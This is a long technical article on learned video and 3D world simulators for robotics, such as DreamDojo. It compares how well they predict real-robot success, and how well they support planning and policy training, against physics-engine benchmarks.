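Learned simulators can run at higher frame rates than DreamDojo. In 2026, Wang, Syed and colleagues presented Interactive World Simulator, a video model that runs at 15 frames per second on one RTX 4090. They report stable interaction for more than ten minutes. They trained it on a moderate amount of robot data for particular tasks, so its range is narrower than DreamDojo's.

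*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) describes a still faster system, 3D World Simulator, which makes 50 predictions per second. Much of its speed comes from working with a coarse 3D grid instead of video frames. Depth cameras record the table as a cloud of coloured points, and a network compresses the cloud into a grid of 32 by 16 by 32 cells. A second network predicts the next grid from the last few grids and the robot's action. It runs once per prediction, while the distilled DreamDojo needs four runs for each latent frame. The system then turns the grid into a 3D scene that it can draw from any angle, including from a camera on the robot's wrist. It can also predict the readings of touch sensors on the fingers.

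The second network's training resembles Self Forcing. The network builds on its own predictions for a gradually increasing number of steps, and its developers add random noise to the earlier grids so that it learns to cope with errors. Over runs of 200 steps on six tasks, including folding cloth and threading a rope, it averaged 23.2 dB, compared with 18.5 dB for a version of Cosmos and 12.6 dB for Interactive World Simulator. That 12.6 dB seems inconsistent with the claim that Interactive World Simulator stays stable for ten minutes, but the team had adapted the model to predict depth and several camera views, which may have lowered its score.

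Training 3D World Simulator also takes comparatively little compute and data. Each of the two networks trains in about 16 hours on one RTX 5090, and each task needs about two hours of robot recordings. But the simulated space measures only 52 by 32 by 28 cm, and the lab needs depth cameras around the table. That would suit a company that packs the same fruit at the same table every day. A company whose robot works in a new kitchen every day would have to record the robot in each kitchen first, while DreamDojo could start from a photograph.

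## Can a learned simulator replace tests on real robots?

A test inside DreamDojo wears out no motors and can't hurt anyone, and resetting the scene only means loading the starting image again. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one campaign in which 2,500 rollouts on real robots took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. It also points out that nobody can return a robot and its objects to exactly the same state every time. If the task is to put a mango in a bag, for example, and the mango lies a little closer to the bag for the second policy, that policy gets an easier test. In a simulator, every policy can start from the same image.

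These benefits are only worth having if a policy that does well in the simulator also does well on the robot.

### The fruit-packing test

Gao and colleagues checked this with an AgiBot robot that packs fruit into a bag. They trained a version of GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's general-purpose robot policy, on recordings of the task, and post-trained DreamDojo-2B on the same recordings. They then tested several checkpoints of the policy, copies saved at different points in training. Early checkpoints usually pack less fruit than later ones, so training one policy produced several versions of varying quality to test.

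The team laid out 20 scenes with different combinations of pears, mangoes, bananas and starfruit. In each scene, a checkpoint made one attempt of about 80 seconds on the real robot and another in DreamDojo, from the same starting image. People scored both attempts by counting the fruit in the bag, with five fruits as 100%, so one fruit changes the average score over 20 scenes by one percentage point.

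The policy was a cut-down version that used one camera and no joint readings, to suit DreamDojo's single camera view. The best current policies need several views.

The simulated success rates followed the real ones closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.995 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.003.

### What the two scores measure

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, give the formulas for both. For N policies, let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated success rate, with R̄ and S̄ as the averages. The Pearson correlation is

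r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )

It equals 1 when the pairs of success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they show no linear trend. MMRV looks only at the ranking:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)]

The 1 followed by a bracket equals 1 if the simulator and real-robot results rank two policies in different orders, and 0 if the order is the same. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real-robot performance among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies. A perfect ranking gives 0.

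Suppose three checkpoints succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 40%, 70% and 55%. It swaps the best two, whose real success rates differ by 0.2. Each of those two adds 0.2 to the total and the worst checkpoint adds nothing, so the MMRV is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. The correlation r is only 0.5. DreamDojo's MMRV is much lower, at 0.003. With six or seven checkpoints, a single swap between two whose real results differed by one fruit would produce that value.

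Now suppose the simulator gives 40%, 55% and 70%. These values lie exactly on the line S = 25 + 0.75R, so r is 1, and the MMRV is 0 because the order is right. But the simulator is badly calibrated, meaning that its percentages don't match the real ones. All three are too high, by 20 points for the worst checkpoint and 10 for the best.

DreamDojo has this flaw because it struggles to simulate subtle failures, so its success rates are often higher than the real ones. An engineer can tolerate that when only choosing which checkpoint to keep, but in a safety test the failure rate itself determines whether the robot is fit for use. Suppose an arm knocks over a glass in 4% of real attempts, and the simulator shows only a quarter of those accidents, roughly the share of failures that the adapted DreamDojo-2B showed in *MiraBench*. The engineer sees an accident rate of 1% and may approve the robot,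 a mistake that an r of 0.995 does not prevent.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

The correlation also depends on how far apart the policies' real success rates are. Suppose a simulator scores one policy 5 percentage points too high, the next 5 too low and the last 5 too high. If the real success rates are 10%, 50% and 90%, r is 0.99. If they are 45%, 50% and 55%, the same errors reduce r to 0.65, and the simulator ranks the worst policy above the middle one. Checkpoints from early and late in training can easily be as far apart as the first set. Late in a project, an engineer is more likely to be choosing between policies as close as the second set.

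*AnyRank* (2026) found this problem in data from RoboArena, a shared benchmark in which many labs test policies on real robot arms and people compare the results without knowing which policy is which. The project evaluated seven of these policies in Ctrl-World, an open video world model. The results correlated strongly with real performance as long as the set included one policy, PG-Bin, but the simulator gave no strong ranking of the other six. Twenty real trials per policy didn't give one either, so other tests with 20 attempts may also be too small to rank policies reliably.

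Gao and colleagues' test was also limited to one task on one robot, and DreamDojo had trained on recordings of that task. All the checkpoints came from one kind of policy, so they probably moved the arm in similar ways and made similar mistakes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. The fruit-packing result is good evidence that DreamDojo can help a team choose between versions of a policy it is already training, but much weaker evidence that DreamDojo could compare two companies' policies in a new kitchen.

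### An outside test with a very different result

No other lab seems to have repeated the fruit-packing test. In June 2026, the newsletter *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* said DreamDojo would remain "a credible bet, not a settled result" until a lab outside Nvidia replicated the 0.995 figure.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026), the nearest thing to a replication, tested DreamDojo and six other learned simulators. It ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, with 50 attempts per policy on each task. It then ran the same policies in the learned simulators and calculated, for each task, how closely their results correlated with those in RoboTwin. DreamDojo's average correlation was −0.307, so policies that did better in RoboTwin tended to do worse in DreamDojo. The best of the seven, DW05, reached 0.597.

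Running the policies in RoboTwin a second time gave a correlation of 0.942 with the first run. Even a perfect copy of the test environment would therefore fall short of 0.995 on this measure, because chance affects every set of attempts. Gao and colleagues' 0.995 is probably partly due to a wide spread between checkpoints, or to luck.

The negative result doesn't refute the one from Gao and colleagues. RoboTwin's images are computer-generated, whereas DreamDojo learned from real video. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also adapted the model themselves, using expert demonstrations, and ran it at five frames per second, about half the rate Gao's team used. But a tool for evaluating policies should still work after some changes of this kind, and the other six models had trouble too.

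Ctrl-World's results show how much the set-up matters. It scored 0.173 in this test, while *BWM* (2026) reports 0.986 for it on another test based on RoboTwin. That test used five versions of a single policy, π0.5, whereas Zhang, Tang and colleagues used three versions of π0.5 and two unrelated policies. They also accounted for disagreement on individual tasks, which good agreement on the overall averages can hide.

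They also examined where and why the policies failed. In one task, a robot has to arrange blocks by size. With one policy, 66% of attempts in RoboTwin failed while the robot was grasping the small block, and 16% while it was placing a block. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. The same shift appeared with all five policies. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on the robot's placing when its grasp was the main problem.

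Zhang, Tang and colleagues also found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy did much better in one than in the other. The learned simulators understated the difference in 95% of comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models, neither of them DreamDojo, predicted any decline, and both put it at 20 points.

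The team also tested a real G1 on sweeping up rubbish and putting clothes in a basket. They sorted its failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. DreamDojo's estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the best model, GE-Sim 2.0.

### Other learned simulators against real robots

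Google DeepMind checked its simulator against real robots much more broadly than Nvidia did. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how the company adapted its Veo 2 video generator to follow robot movements and produce four camera views at once. The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although each attempt lasted only eight seconds, a tenth as long as the fruit-packing attempts.

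They also tested changes to the scene by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting image, then building the same scene in reality. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would reduce performance the most and stray toys the least. Across these changes, r was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The lower correlation is unsurprising because this use is more demanding than choosing a checkpoint.

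Earlier projects had tried automatic scoring. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, WorldGym runs a policy in a video model and uses a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to score the result. WorldEval instead controls its video model with a compact representation of the policy's behaviour.

*RoboWorld* scored 4,186 simulated rollouts automatically. It ran eight policies for 30 seconds at a time from the opening images of RoboArena tests, and used GPT-4o to grade their progress from 0 to 5. Partial grades matter because a simulated banana may vanish after the robot has picked it up correctly, and a pass-or-fail score would count this as the policy's failure. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.989, and agreement improved as the number and variety of trials increased. The evaluation took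 100 hours on an H100, which would cost $300 at the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour, or about 7 cents per rollout.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also reports a high r, 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002, for six RoboArena policies over 90 matched sessions, but this result needs more caution. The paper's world model received each policy's whole sequence of commands along with the first image. The policy never had to react to the generated video, so a simulated orange in the wrong place couldn't change its commands. If those commands came from the real sessions, as the matching suggests, someone had to run the real test before the simulated one.

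In *ProWorld* (2026), the policies did react to the generated video. Across 12 pairings of a policy with a real task, the model's predictions correlated with real results at r = 0.95, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for the newer Cosmos 3 Nano. So learned simulators can predict real results well, but some do so much better than others. Ma, Wang and colleagues analysed seven video world models and concluded that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more for predicting real results than producing realistic pictures.

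### Errors in both directions

Learned simulators can overstate or understate success, so engineers can't correct all of them by subtracting the same amount. Google DeepMind's simulator gave success rates below the real ones. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) also found that world models tended to underestimate policies before the team adapted the models to its robot's data. By contrast, both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality.

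A single model can also err in both directions. DreamDojo overestimated success with the fruit, but Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that it greatly underestimated success in LIBERO, another conventional simulator. In one task, which requires picking up a can of soup, three policies failed at the first grasp in 18% to 36% of attempts in LIBERO and at least 98% in DreamDojo.

Even within one test, the error can change with the quality of the policy. *ProWorld* fitted a line to its results before adding recordings of failures to the training data:

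S = 0.76R + 18.41

A policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 34% of the time in the simulator, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would appear at 79%, so the simulator is accurate for good policies but overestimates bad ones. Adding failures to the simulator's training data changed the fitted line to S = 0.82R + 10.53, where S is the simulated success rate and R is the real one, both in percent. This lowered the weak policy's estimate to 27%. An engineer could use such a line to correct the simulator's results, but fitting it requires tests on real robots, and it might not hold for the next task.

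Two projects have had some success with calibration. *PrimeSim* matched the success rates of eight policies to within 2.8 points on average and 7 at worst. In Li and colleagues' test of DreamTrue, extra training on altered commands cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1. Both comparisons were against a conventional simulator, which is probably easier to imitate than a real tabletop scene.

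In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that would correct world models that predict success too often. They took recordings of successful attempts, altered the commands by varying amounts, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. They then trained existing world models on both the failures and the successes. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that a model rated as successes fell from 80% to an average of 38%. On a real arm, the generated outcome looked more like a success than a failure in 27 of 30 failed attempts before this training, and in 10 of 30 afterwards.

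In the simulated tasks, the repair raised the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly rated as failures from 31% to 38%. A model can always look less optimistic by predicting failure more often, so it also needs to be tested on successes. The real-arm version also required somebody to make a robot fail on purpose and pick up the cup afterwards. Xu and colleagues didn't try the repair on DreamDojo.

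### The same job with a physics engine

Engineers can also evaluate policies in a physics engine. In 2024, SIMPLER showed that this could work for policies trained on real robots. It pasted the background from a real photograph behind the simulated robot and objects. Jain and colleagues explain that this method fails for a camera on the robot's wrist, because the background has to change as the wrist moves, and that most general-purpose policies now use such a camera.

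PolaRiS builds the whole scene in 3D. Someone films the room for two to five minutes, and software turns the film into small coloured discs that it can draw from any angle. The software also extracts a mesh, which Isaac Sim uses to compute contacts. A generative model makes the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total, so PolaRiS already removes much of the labour that DreamDojo avoids.

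Jain and colleagues tested four policies in six scenes, with 20 real attempts per policy in each scene and 50 in its simulated copy. The average r was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. They also ran the same policies in Ctrl-World, a learned simulator, which allowed a rare direct comparison with a physics engine. Ctrl-World often generated objects that changed or vanished during contact. Its MMRV was 0.22, meaning that, on average, each policy's worst ranking mistake involved a 22-point gap in real performance.

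The physics engine did clearly better, but its developers ran the comparison, and Ctrl-World is an early model. The two approaches now match RoboArena's results about equally well, with correlations (r) of 0.98 for the engine-based PolaRiS and 0.989 for the learned simulator *RoboWorld*. *RoboLab* (2026), another engine-based test, ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, though r was only 0.68. That comparison used RoboArena's chess-style ratings, which need not rise linearly with success, so the ranking is a better guide than r.

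| Source | Simulator | Real-world comparison | Policies | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned | One fruit-packing task | Checkpoints of one policy | 0.995 |
| *RoboWorld* | Learned | RoboArena | 8 | 0.989 |
| *ProWorld* | Learned | 12 policy–task pairings | Several | 0.95 |
| Jain and colleagues | Engine | Six scenes | 4 | 0.9 |
| Jain and colleagues | Engine | RoboArena | 4 | 0.98 |
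| *RoboLab* | Engine | RoboArena | 4 | 0.68 |

The rows involve different policies and tasks, so a difference of a few hundredths means nothing.

Policies trained on camera images may not work well with a physics engine's computer graphics. Jain and colleagues had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations before the rankings became reliable. In *MESA* (2026), policies trained only on real recordings succeeded too rarely to rank. Versions trained on the benchmark's own data produced a ranking that matched RoboArena's except for one swapped pair, but nobody would install those versions on a robot. DreamDojo's images resemble a camera's, so Gao and colleagues could skip this extra training.

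Unrealistic scenes can also make an engine's results useless. Nearly all of Jain and colleagues' policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time in LIBERO, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. PolaRiS handles only rigid objects well. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends the approach to soft objects by adjusting a simulated object until it moves like the real one in a video. That would help with the packing arm's bag, but someone would first have to be filmed handling the bag.

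### Looking for accidents

Google DeepMind also used its simulator to look for dangerous behaviour, which is hard to provoke safely on a real robot. The team added hazards to images of the robot's table and ran the policy in the simulator. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. It also closed a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

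The simulator can help find possible accidents even if its percentages are inaccurate. Somebody can check each simulated accident with a dummy hand, and ruling out a false alarm takes a few minutes. But a lack of accidents in the simulator is only weak evidence of safety, since it may be unable to generate some kinds of accident.

An engineer still needs real attempts to show that accidents are rare. A robot with a 1% accident rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without an accident (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean attempts are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. At 2.4 minutes each, they take 12 hours. Simulated attempts can't count towards the 300 unless the engineer knows what share of accidents the simulator misses, but they can help the engineer choose which checkpoint to test on the real robot.

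## Can a robot learn or plan inside a learned simulator?

Gao and colleagues used DreamDojo for policy evaluation, planning and live teleoperation. They did not train a policy by trial and error inside it, and nobody else appears to have published such an experiment since. The missing experiment is a large gap in the case for "Simulation 2.0", because time, wear, safety and resets matter most when a robot is learning. A person can put the fruit back after each of a hundred test attempts, but reinforcement learning may need many thousands. Other teams have trained policies inside other learned simulators and run them on real robots, which provides at least some evidence on whether the idea works.

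### Choosing among five proposals

Planning leaves the policy unchanged and runs the simulator while the robot works. Gao and colleagues tried this with the fruit-packing robot in 10 scenes. Each decision took four steps:

1. Five checkpoints of the policy received the current camera image, and each proposed a short series of motor commands.
2. The distilled DreamDojo generated a video of what each proposal would lead to.
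3. A separate network, the value model, estimated from each video how much time the robot would still need to finish its current subtask, such as picking up a mango.
4. The robot carried out the proposal with the lowest estimate.

Suppose one checkpoint closes the gripper too early and knocks the mango away, while another waits. If DreamDojo predicts both results correctly, the value model will estimate a longer remaining time for the early grasp, and the robot will wait. If DreamDojo wrongly shows the early grasp succeeding, the value model can't detect the error.

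The value model learned from recordings that people had already divided into subtasks, so nobody had to write a scoring rule for fruit. It scores four frames at a time and averages the results along the video. It stops averaging where the estimated time starts to rise again, since a rise usually means the next subtask has begun.

Gao and colleagues tested two groups of checkpoints. In the group whose checkpoints varied more in quality, planning improved the success rate by 17% over the best single checkpoint. They don't say whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If it is percentage points, and a full score again meant five fruits per scene, the robot packed eight or nine more fruits out of 50.

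Planning also succeeded nearly twice as often as choosing among the proposals at random. That comparison is less impressive, because random choice often picks a weak checkpoint's proposal, and no engineer would run a robot that way. The other group, mainly checkpoints from late in training, showed a smaller gain, though Gao and colleagues still describe it as nearly twofold.

### Planning only at the difficult moment

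A team from two Hong Kong universities and Northwestern University has since used DreamDojo to plan more delicate work. *DreamAvoid* (2026) describes a robot that puts a sleeve on a cup, plugs in a charger, opens a cap and inserts a screw.

The team first checked whether DreamDojo's video helps to predict failure. They took recordings of 40 attempts at plugging in the charger, 22 of which had failed, and stopped each recording a second or two before contact. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash then predicted the outcome. Given the upcoming joint commands as text, it was right 57.5% of the time, mostly because it predicted failure for almost every attempt. With DreamDojo's video of the same commands, its accuracy rose to 80%, and it caught 16 of the 22 failures with only two false alarms.

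DreamDojo did much worse on failures in *MiraBench*, where the adapted models showed at most 23% of them. The tests differ in many ways. In this one, a plug a second away from the socket may already be visibly out of line, which would make the failure easier to predict.

In the full system, a small network monitors the cameras and detects when the robot is about to reach a critical moment. The policy then generates eight slightly different proposals, the distilled DreamDojo predicts their results, and a value model picks one. This happens only one to three times per attempt and takes an estimated 2.7 to 7.3 seconds in total.

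In 160 real attempts, the robot succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the same policy without planning. Choosing at random among the eight proposals gave 45%, so the improvement came from predicting and scoring the results rather than from having more options. An existing method that plans throughout the attempt reached 54.4%. The team also trained DreamDojo and the value model on the robot's own failures and near misses, which accounted for 5.6 points of the gain.

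The improvement was much smaller in RoboTwin, the conventional simulator, where success rose from 66.3% to 70.8% across eight tasks. Planning probably helps most when success depends on one brief moment, as with a plug. But planning doesn't improve the policy, so the robot needs a GPU and a pause at every critical moment for as long as it is in service.

### Demonstrations without a robot

DreamDojo could also help a policy learn by supplying demonstrations. When a person controls the simulated G1 live, the commands and generated frames form the same kind of recording that a real robot produces. If these recordings were as good as real ones, the three hours per day that Fan estimates for each robot would no longer limit how much data a lab could collect. Gao and colleagues showed that live control works, but they did not train a policy on the recordings, so nobody knows how useful they are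 for training.

Wang and colleagues measured this for their video model, Interactive World Simulator. A person used a keyboard or a hand-held replica of the robot's arms to record 100 demonstrations per task inside the simulator, and others on the real robot. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, sweeping up a pile, putting a mug on a plate and threading a rope through clips. The team also repeated the block task in MuJoCo. They trained several kinds of policy on each set and reported these average scores:

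| Policy | Trained on simulated demonstrations | Trained on real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data are comparable. That is fair for Diffusion Policy and ACT, where differences of two or three points mean nothing because each real-world result rests on only ten attempts, but it is too generous for π0.5, which lost almost 16 points. The π0.5 result matters most for DreamDojo because π0.5 is the general-purpose policy of the three, the kind that many labs now start from.

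The simulator also needed real data. For each task, someone spent about six hours recording 600 episodes of the robot moving objects around. At that pace, recording 100 real demonstrations would have taken about an hour. The simulator saves robot time only if the lab records many more demonstrations or wants several people to record at once.

### Trial and error in generated video

Reinforcement learning removes the human operator as well. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, give a clear example of the loop:

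1. The policy receives a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as to put an aubergine in the sink.
2. It chooses motor commands, with some randomness. The world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to them. This continues for up to 40 steps.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, examines the finished video and gives it 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
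4. After eight attempts from the same photograph, training makes the commands from the successful attempts more likely and those from the failed attempts less likely.

The improved policy then makes the next set of attempts. The size of each correction depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group. If rₖ is the score of attempt k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, its advantage is

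Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training pushes the policy strongly toward the two successes and weakly away from the six failures. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

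Training inside a learned model is a much older idea than video generators. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the Dreamer family of methods learns a compact model of an environment from real experience and then trains a policy entirely on the model's predictions. Sharma and colleagues point out that such work has mostly been limited to games and visually simple simulations, where data is plentiful. Correcting a faulty model takes longer with a robot arm, which has to collect new data through physical trials, than in a game, where a program can play another thousand rounds overnight.

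Computing costs probably don't explain why nobody has published this experiment with DreamDojo. If a lab trained the fruit-packing policy with 50 updates, each based on 160 attempts of 80 seconds, it would need 6.4 million frames. The distilled model could generate them in about a week on one H100, for roughly $500 at the price assumed earlier. Running the policy and scoring the videos would add to the cost, but a robotics lab could still afford it. It would be harder to ensure that the scores were meaningful.

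### Where the score comes from

A physics engine can calculate whether an attempt succeeded. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) trains policies in simulated 3D scenes and uses this rule for placing object A on object B:

success = contact(A, B) ∧ ¬contact(A, table) ∧ ¬contact(A, robot)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The robot has placed the orange on the plate when the orange touches the plate but not the table or the gripper. The engine already computes every contact to move the objects, so this check takes almost no extra computation. In generated video, an orange that the gripper still holds just above the plate can look much like one resting on the plate.

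Exact positions also allow partial credit. When Sharma and colleagues trained a policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator, it usually moved in the right direction but rarely finished the task. Almost every attempt scored 0, which gave the policy little to learn from. They solved this by adding up smaller rewards for progress at each step.

A learned simulator needs another network to measure progress. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes comparing the predicted scene with a photograph of the goal. Its world model predicts a list of numbers, z, that summarises the image, rather than the image itself. The reward is the negative mean squared distance between z and the summary of the goal photograph. This gives a score at every step and works for any task whose goal someone can photograph. But a block a centimetre off its target and about to fall may score almost as well as one in the right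 place.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *VLAW* that an off-the-shelf vision-language model judged robot videos too inaccurately, so they trained it further on real attempts that people had labelled. They also accepted a video as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer false successes but discards some genuine ones.

Video also lacks readings from the robot's joints, which many policies need. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, fill them in by assuming that each joint has reached the position in the last command:

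ŝₜ₊₁ = aₜ

This is reasonable while the arm moves through empty air. But when a real gripper closes on an orange, the fruit stops the fingers early, and a policy could use the gripper's position reading to tell a good grasp from a miss. Under this rule, the reading is fully closed in both cases, so a policy can't learn to tell them apart from it.

### When the policy profits from errors

A policy can learn to rely on a simulator's errors, such as a gripper passing through a bag. Researchers call this model exploitation. It happens because training makes high-scoring commands more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

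The *PolySim* tests suggest that policies can exploit faults in physics engines too. But an engineer who notices such a fault can look up the engine's contact settings and change them. In a video model, the fault is somewhere among billions of weights, and the usual fix is to train on more data.

DreamDojo's tendency to show failures as successes would also weaken the training signal. Suppose a careful grasp works 90% of the time in reality and a careless one 30%, and the simulator shows three-quarters of the failures as successes, roughly as the adapted DreamDojo-2B did in *MiraBench*. The careful grasp then appears to work 97.5% of the time and the careless one 82.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 15. Once the policy grasps carefully, about 82% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no visible failure (0.975⁸ ≈ 0.82), compared with 43% in reality, and the policy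 learns nothing from those groups.

In this example, training still favours the careful grasp but takes longer. Training goes wrong when the simulator's errors favour one movement over another. If careless grasps are quick, and the simulator shows quick grasps succeeding more often than slow ones, the policy will learn careless grasps.

The problem also tends to grow during training. As the policy changes, its commands resemble those in the simulator's training recordings less, so the simulator's predictions become less reliable in the situations where the policy has begun to depend on them.

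### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to run the changing policy on a real robot and train the simulator on the results. Guo and colleagues tested this by replaying commands from 50 real clips, 20 of which showed failures, in Ctrl-World. After training on expert demonstrations, the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After further training on the policy's own real attempts, it got only one of them wrong. Its errors on the 30 successes rose from two to four, but that is a good trade-off for reinforcement learning. However, this remedy requires more real-robot work, because somebody has to reset the scene after every new attempt.

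Short rollouts also help, because errors have less time to build up. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a task that lasts about 70 seconds. Two robot arms position the base of a box, put a phone in it, turn the lid the right way up and close it. Instead of always simulating the whole task, the team could start the simulator from real recordings of the moment at which each stage begins. They trained the same policy in several ways and gave each version 20 real attempts:

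| Training | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% |
| Whole task in the simulator, one score at the end | 50% |
| Whole task in the simulator, a score for each stage | 55% |
| Final stage only | 50% |
| Short rollouts, mostly from stages the policy often reached | 20% |
| Short rollouts, equally from all four stages | 75% |

The version with the 20% result used the same simulator and the same short rollouts as the best one, but it practised the final stage less. On the real robot, it closed the lid in 4 of the 18 attempts that got that far, compared with 15 of 16 for the best version. Short rollouts therefore need to cover the whole task. Even then, training on separate stages won't penalise the robot for putting the phone down at an angle that counts as a success but makes the lid harder to close.

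Another approach gives less weight to predictions that seem doubtful. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) assigns a trust score to each short piece of generated video. Pieces with high scores appear more often in training and count for more, and the policy also keeps training on real attempts. Anyone who trained a policy in DreamDojo would have to add such a score.

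A lab can also keep the policy close to its original behaviour. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* does this on the grounds that a competent policy needs only small refinements. The restriction makes exploitation less likely, but it also stops the policy from learning a very different way to do the task.

Reinforcement learning has to try variations of the robot's commands, usually by adding separate noise to each one. Zhou and colleagues found that this makes the simulated arm shake, which can degrade the world model's predictions. They instead added the same offset to every command in a short block, so that the whole movement shifts smoothly. In RoboTwin, a policy that started with a 70.7% success rate at adjusting a bottle reached 91.8% with the shared offset and 74.2% with separate noise.

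### Results on real robots

Sharma and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a learned simulator and a physics engine. They further trained the same starting policy in either their video model or SIMPLER, then tested each version with 50 real-world attempts at each of four tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Further training in SIMPLER | Further training in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
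| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Training in the video model gave better results than training in SIMPLER on three of the four tasks, by wide margins with the aubergine, even though it didn't include any of these tasks. The SIMPLER training included digital copies of all four test set-ups.

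The result is still weaker evidence against physics engines in general. SIMPLER's developers built it to evaluate policies, not train them, and the two versions used different scoring rules. Ma and colleagues used Isaac Lab to train peg-inserting policies that relied on force readings, and their results show that an engine can do far better on a task that suits it. Sharma and colleagues did show that a policy can practise in generated video and improve on a real robot, which many of the errors described above gave reason to doubt.

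Training on a single photograph of the test scene raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but generally made the policy worse at other tasks. A factory robot with one job might benefit from this, but a household robot would not.

Guo and colleagues chose more difficult materials. Their robot arm stacked blocks, opened books, wiped marks off a whiteboard with a tissue, scooped up snacks and drew circles. The policy started from 25 demonstrations of each kind of task. In each of two rounds, the team recorded 50 real attempts per kind of task, used them to improve the world model, and generated 500 more attempts inside it. The policy then learned to imitate the successful attempts, both real and generated. This method is simpler than the reinforcement learning loop above and gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors.

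Success rose by 39.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues credit 11.6 of those points to the generated attempts, so most of the improvement came from practice on the real robot. But the generated attempts required no extra resets, and they helped on tasks with tissues and loose peanuts, which would be hard to build in a physics engine.

Zhou and colleagues relied more heavily on the simulator. They recorded 100 demonstrations and 120 real attempts for each of six tasks, which included precise insertion and handling soft objects with two arms. One policy then practised all six tasks in the learned simulator, with no further real data. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8% (from 47 to 67 of 120 real attempts), and it improved on every task. These figures compare the policy before and after this practice, so they don't show how much learning directly from the recorded attempts would have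 helped.

A separate test in RoboTwin helps to answer that. Zhou and colleagues treated RoboTwin as the real world and trained a learned simulator to imitate it. They then compared practice in the imitation with practice in RoboTwin itself:

| Training | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Practice in RoboTwin, limited attempts | 68.8% | 79.3% |
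| Practice in the learned simulator | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Practice in RoboTwin, unlimited attempts | 94.5% | 98.8% |

When real attempts were scarce, using them to build a simulator worked much better here than using them directly for reinforcement learning. Training in the learned simulator instead of the original computer-generated world lowered scores by only three to five points. The test covered just two short tasks, and a computer-generated world is easier to imitate than a real kitchen, but these results are the best evidence that a learned simulator can get more training out of a small amount of robot time.

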